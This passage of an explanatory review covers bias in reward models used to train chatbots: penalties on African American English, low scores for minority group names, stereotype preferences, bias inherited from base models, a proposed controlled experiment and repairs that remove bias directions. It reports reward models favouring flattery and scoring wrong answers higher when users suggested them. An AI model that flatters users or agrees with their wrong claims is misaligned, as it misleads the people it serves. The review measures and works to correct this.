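The drop in accuracy, if it is real, could also occur without biased labels. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the data used to train reward models, and models generally do worse on text that is rare in their training data. AAE speakers would still get worse service, but improving it would take more examples in AAE, since relabelling the existing ones wouldn't help much.

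A preference for answers in standard English is also not necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Ranking human replies raises a different problem, because the reward model may then mark down what AAE speakers themselves have written.

### Names of groups

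Tests with group names avoid the translation problem. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens per model, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Love" and "freedom" scored well. One model ranked "blacks" near the very bottom, among slurs and words for killing, and another ranked "homosexuals" second to last, among fragments of computer code.

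The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things or ideas from Wikipedia and choose the one they rank higher. The data contained 1.8 million choices by 12,515 people about more than 7,000 items. Human voters ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591.

The gap is striking, but the comparison is rough. The voters were volunteers who may not represent the public, and they saw pictures and chose between two items at a time. The models judged each item as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Naming an ethnic group in reply would be odd, and in some contexts offensive, so a low reward isn't always a mistake. A model might also treat "Black people" differently in a paragraph about history.

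Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores are a side effect of training reward models to prefer harmless responses. Names of minority groups appear often in unsafe responses, which are marked as rejected in the training data, so a reward model may learn to penalise the name itself. The same mechanism made Jigsaw's early classifier score "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Two details fit this explanation. The models also ranked sexual topics far lower than people did. Voters placed "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models placed it 5,913th on average. And when the researchers searched for the short answers that one model scored lowest, they found "Jews" among the results both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A model that had learned hostility to Jews should have scored the word high as an answer to the second question. A low score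 on both looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all, though meaningless code also scored low on both.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the developers of these reward models documented their training data poorly and the researchers didn't retrain a model without the suspected examples. Even if harmlessness training is responsible, its labels may have come from people or language-model judges rather than a toxicity classifier.

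### Opinions and stereotypes

Reward models may also favour some people's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys. For each question $q$, Elle turned the rewards for the possible answers $c$ into percentages:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but their rankings of which groups they matched best were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and least matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

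These results are not enough to conclude that reward models favour Southerners, because the formula depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their order. If one model gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, the percentages are 73 and 27. If another model gives the same answers 5 and 0, the percentages are 99 and 1, although both models rank the answers in the same order. A model with small rewards has almost even percentages, so it will most resemble a group whose members are evenly divided. This could explain part of the agreement between the seven models.

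Elle also tried telling the models which group to answer for, in three different ways. This hardly improved the match with that group, and most models did better without it. On a test of stereotypes, the added descriptions made two of five models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely. Most of these results date from the third quarter of 2024, so the models are fairly old, but the results give reason not to rely on a prompt to correct a reward model.

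*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) looked at stereotypes in more detail, with 27 models. Its main test gives a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. For example, after "He is an Arab from the Middle East", one continuation calls the man a pacifist and the other calls him a probable terrorist. The table shows how often Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher. The percentages are calculated from the log-odds in the paper.

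| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. The religion figure is uncertain because it is based on few pairs, but the same pattern appeared in most of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. In a larger group of 16 models trained specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, and none significantly preferred the reverse in either category. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype.

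The results on race don't necessarily contradict the low rank of "Black people", because both continuations in a pair are about the same person or group. A penalty on the group's name would lower both scores equally, so the test wouldn't detect it. A reward model could well have learned to give lower scores both to hostile claims about a race and to any mention of that race, especially if its training data contained many hostile claims and few friendly mentions.

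A reward model can also penalize stereotypes so heavily that it prefers irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B strongly preferred anti-stereotypes about race and religion, but in 56% of pairs it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fitted the context. The other four models did this in 5% to 13% of pairs. A developer who used InternLM2-7B to choose between responses might therefore get irrelevant ones.

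But this result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B's figure fell to about 13%. Its overall preference for anti-stereotypes also reversed, from 59% of pairs to 45%. Anyone who audits a reward model should try more than one wording before drawing conclusions from a gap of this size.

### What the base model contributes

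Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs. The reward model may keep some of what the language model learned from its original text, so it could be biased even if the preference labels have no fault. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found signs of this. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared only models from the same base-model family.

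Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference pairs and settings. They then compared the reward models' scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with their scores for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

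The Llama-based models ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the relationship words lower. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Changing the dataset made little difference. Using more data helped, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely close the gap. In a further experiment, 100,000 pairs weren't enough to close the gap between Alibaba's Qwen models and the Llama and Gemma models.

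The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave the two kinds of words before any reward training, and the gap between "freedom" and "love" tended to grow with model size. This is strong evidence that reward models inherit some of their preferences from these original models. The experiment didn't test for bias about dialect or minority groups, but reward models could plausibly inherit that too, since nearly all the language models in the text-annotation study described earlier rated AAE speakers as more toxic.

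But inheritance can't be the whole explanation. Two of the models that Mire and colleagues tested, OffsetBias and GRM, come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On the human-written pairs, OffsetBias scored mainstream English higher by 0.25 standard deviations, while GRM scored AAE higher by 0.26. Something in their later training must have caused this difference, though it could have been the training method as much as the labels.

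There is better evidence that labels alone can change a reward model. Movva and colleagues greatly improved a reward model's safety score by swapping the labels on 1,000 pairs. Their experiment was about refusals, which are much more obvious than dialect, but it shows that a consistent error in a small set of labels can have a large effect.

The base model matters again when a developer uses the reward model to train a language model. Rearranging the equation behind DPO shows how the two influences combine for any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt:

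$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is the language model's preference before this training. The second is the difference in reward divided by $\beta$, which sets how strongly the training keeps the model near its starting point. When $\beta$ is small, even a modest penalty has a large effect. In the earlier two-candidate calculation, a reward model learned to subtract 0.57 from responses with a harmless marker. That penalty would divide the odds of a marked response against an otherwise equal unmarked one by $e^{5.7}$, or about 300, with $\beta=0.1$, but by only 1.8 with $\beta=1$.

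These figures describe the best possible model under the reward, and real training usually stops well short of it. The effect also depends on how the model writes before this training. A chatbot that almost never writes in AAE can't lose much of it, but it may often mention minority groups by name. Developers should therefore look for damage first in answers about minority groups and in answers to people who write in AAE or ask for a reply in it.

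### An experiment that changes only the labeller

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the toxicity labeller. Xu and colleagues compared detoxification methods that all relied on the same labels, while the tests of public reward models compared systems that differed in many ways. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* varied the base model and the preference data, but not who or what judged toxicity.

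Ali and colleagues came closer when they trained the same language models on either women's or men's toxicity ratings. Whose ratings they used made a small difference to how toxic the models' responses were. But the ratings came directly from people rather than from a classifier, and they didn't measure how the models treated a dialect or a group. Wehner and Fritz changed what ranked the responses, from Detoxify's classifier to probes, but they didn't test for bias against dialects or groups either.

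A more decisive experiment would keep the prompts, candidate responses, base model and training settings the same and change only the toxicity scores. The candidates could be replies to 10,000 forum posts, with AAE and mainstream English mixed in the same threads. The researchers would rank them in three ways:

- with a classifier trained on the existing Jigsaw labels
- with the same kind of classifier, trained on the same comments after people who know AAE had relabelled them
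- at random

They would train a reward model on the most and least toxic replies in each thread and repeat the whole procedure with a second base model. The random ranking is meant to show how much bias comes from the base model, because random labels can't teach a consistent preference for either variety.

The main outcome could be the share $S$ of matched, human-written pairs in which the reward model scores the mainstream version higher. For a given base model $m$, the effect of the labels is

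$$S(\text{old labels},m)-S(\text{new labels},m)$$

and for a given set of labels $\ell$, the effect of the base model is

$$S(\ell,m_1)-S(\ell,m_2)$$

If the classifier's bias reaches the reward model, the old labels should give a clearly higher $S$ than the new ones. If the bias comes from the base model, $S$ should be about the same for all three rankings but differ between the two base models. Both effects could be present, and this design would show which is larger.

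To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift in $S$ from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,600 matched pairs for each reward model. The human-written collection that Mire and colleagues used has 2,365 pairs. A larger test set wouldn't remove chance differences between training runs, so the researchers would also need to train each reward model several times from different random starting points.

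They could then use the same pairs to train language models with DPO, and have AAE speakers rate the models' answers to prompts in both varieties without knowing which model wrote them. This step matters because a reward model's bias might shrink or grow when it passes to a language model.

### Repairing a trained reward model

Developers who find a bias can correct the pairs and train again, for instance by swapping faulty labels as Movva and colleagues did or by adding ties. A cheaper option is to edit the finished reward model. Many reward models compute the final score as a weighted sum of internal features:

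$$r=w^\top h+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers the network produces for a prompt and response, $w$ is a list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. If a bias corresponds to one direction in $h$, a developer can remove that direction without changing anything else.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. To find the direction for length, they took pairs of correct answers to the same question, one long and one short. They subtracted the average $h$ of the short answers from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $p$. They then replaced every $h$ with

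$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

which has no component along $p$.

An invented example with two features shows the effect. Suppose the first number in $h$ represents dialect, the second represents politeness, and their weights are −0.5 and 1. A polite reply in AAE with $h=(1,2)$ gets a reward of 1.5, while an equally polite one in mainstream English with $h=(0,2)$ gets 2. Removing the first direction turns both into $(0,2)$, so both get 2. An insult with $h=(0,-2)$ still gets −2.

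Removing the length direction from an older reward model that favoured long answers cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. The method also reduced biases against answers that express uncertainty and, in several models, biases towards options in particular positions. Removing all three kinds of direction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

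The edit failed on two other biases. Each of the five models scored a wrong answer higher because the user had suggested it, on between 24% and 63% of the questions it otherwise got right. The edit couldn't reduce this bias without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The models also rewarded or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, which Fein and colleagues also class as a bias that a simple edit can't fix. They suspect that fairness belongs in the same category, because such biases are hard to separate from useful information.

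*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several features at once, including length, confidence and flattery. The method first learns a direction for each feature, partly from rewritten responses in which only that feature changes. For a new dataset, it then identifies which features influence the rewards most and adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce their influence. It doesn't require preference labels. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five reward models on three tests of bias, with the stronger of two retraining methods for comparison.

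| Test | Retraining | Editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +4.8 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | +4.6 | +6.9 |

These are large gains for a repair that takes so little effort, but many errors remain. On Arena-StyleConflict, where the better response has the less attractive style, average accuracy rose from about 33% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The improvement carried over to language models. When Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to choose between responses and to train two language models, the answers became less wordy and less flattering, and their quality stayed about the same according to a language-model judge.

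These results are mostly about style, so it is unclear whether the same edits would work for dialect or group names. Fein and colleagues mention one hopeful precedent, an earlier experiment that removed directions from a tweet classifier to reduce unwanted biases. But removing all information about dialect has the same drawback as the adversarial training described earlier.

A developer could also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones after their developers had tried to stop them from favouring long answers. A similar overcorrection for dialect would give AAE replies extra reward even when they were insulting.

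The edit also depends on which examples the developer used to find the dialect direction. If they were mainstream text paired with software translations into AAE, the edit might remove little more than a penalty on odd spellings. Pairs that AAE speakers wrote or checked would be a better basis. The developer should then test the repaired model on held-out pairs and on real insults in AAE, which it should still score low.
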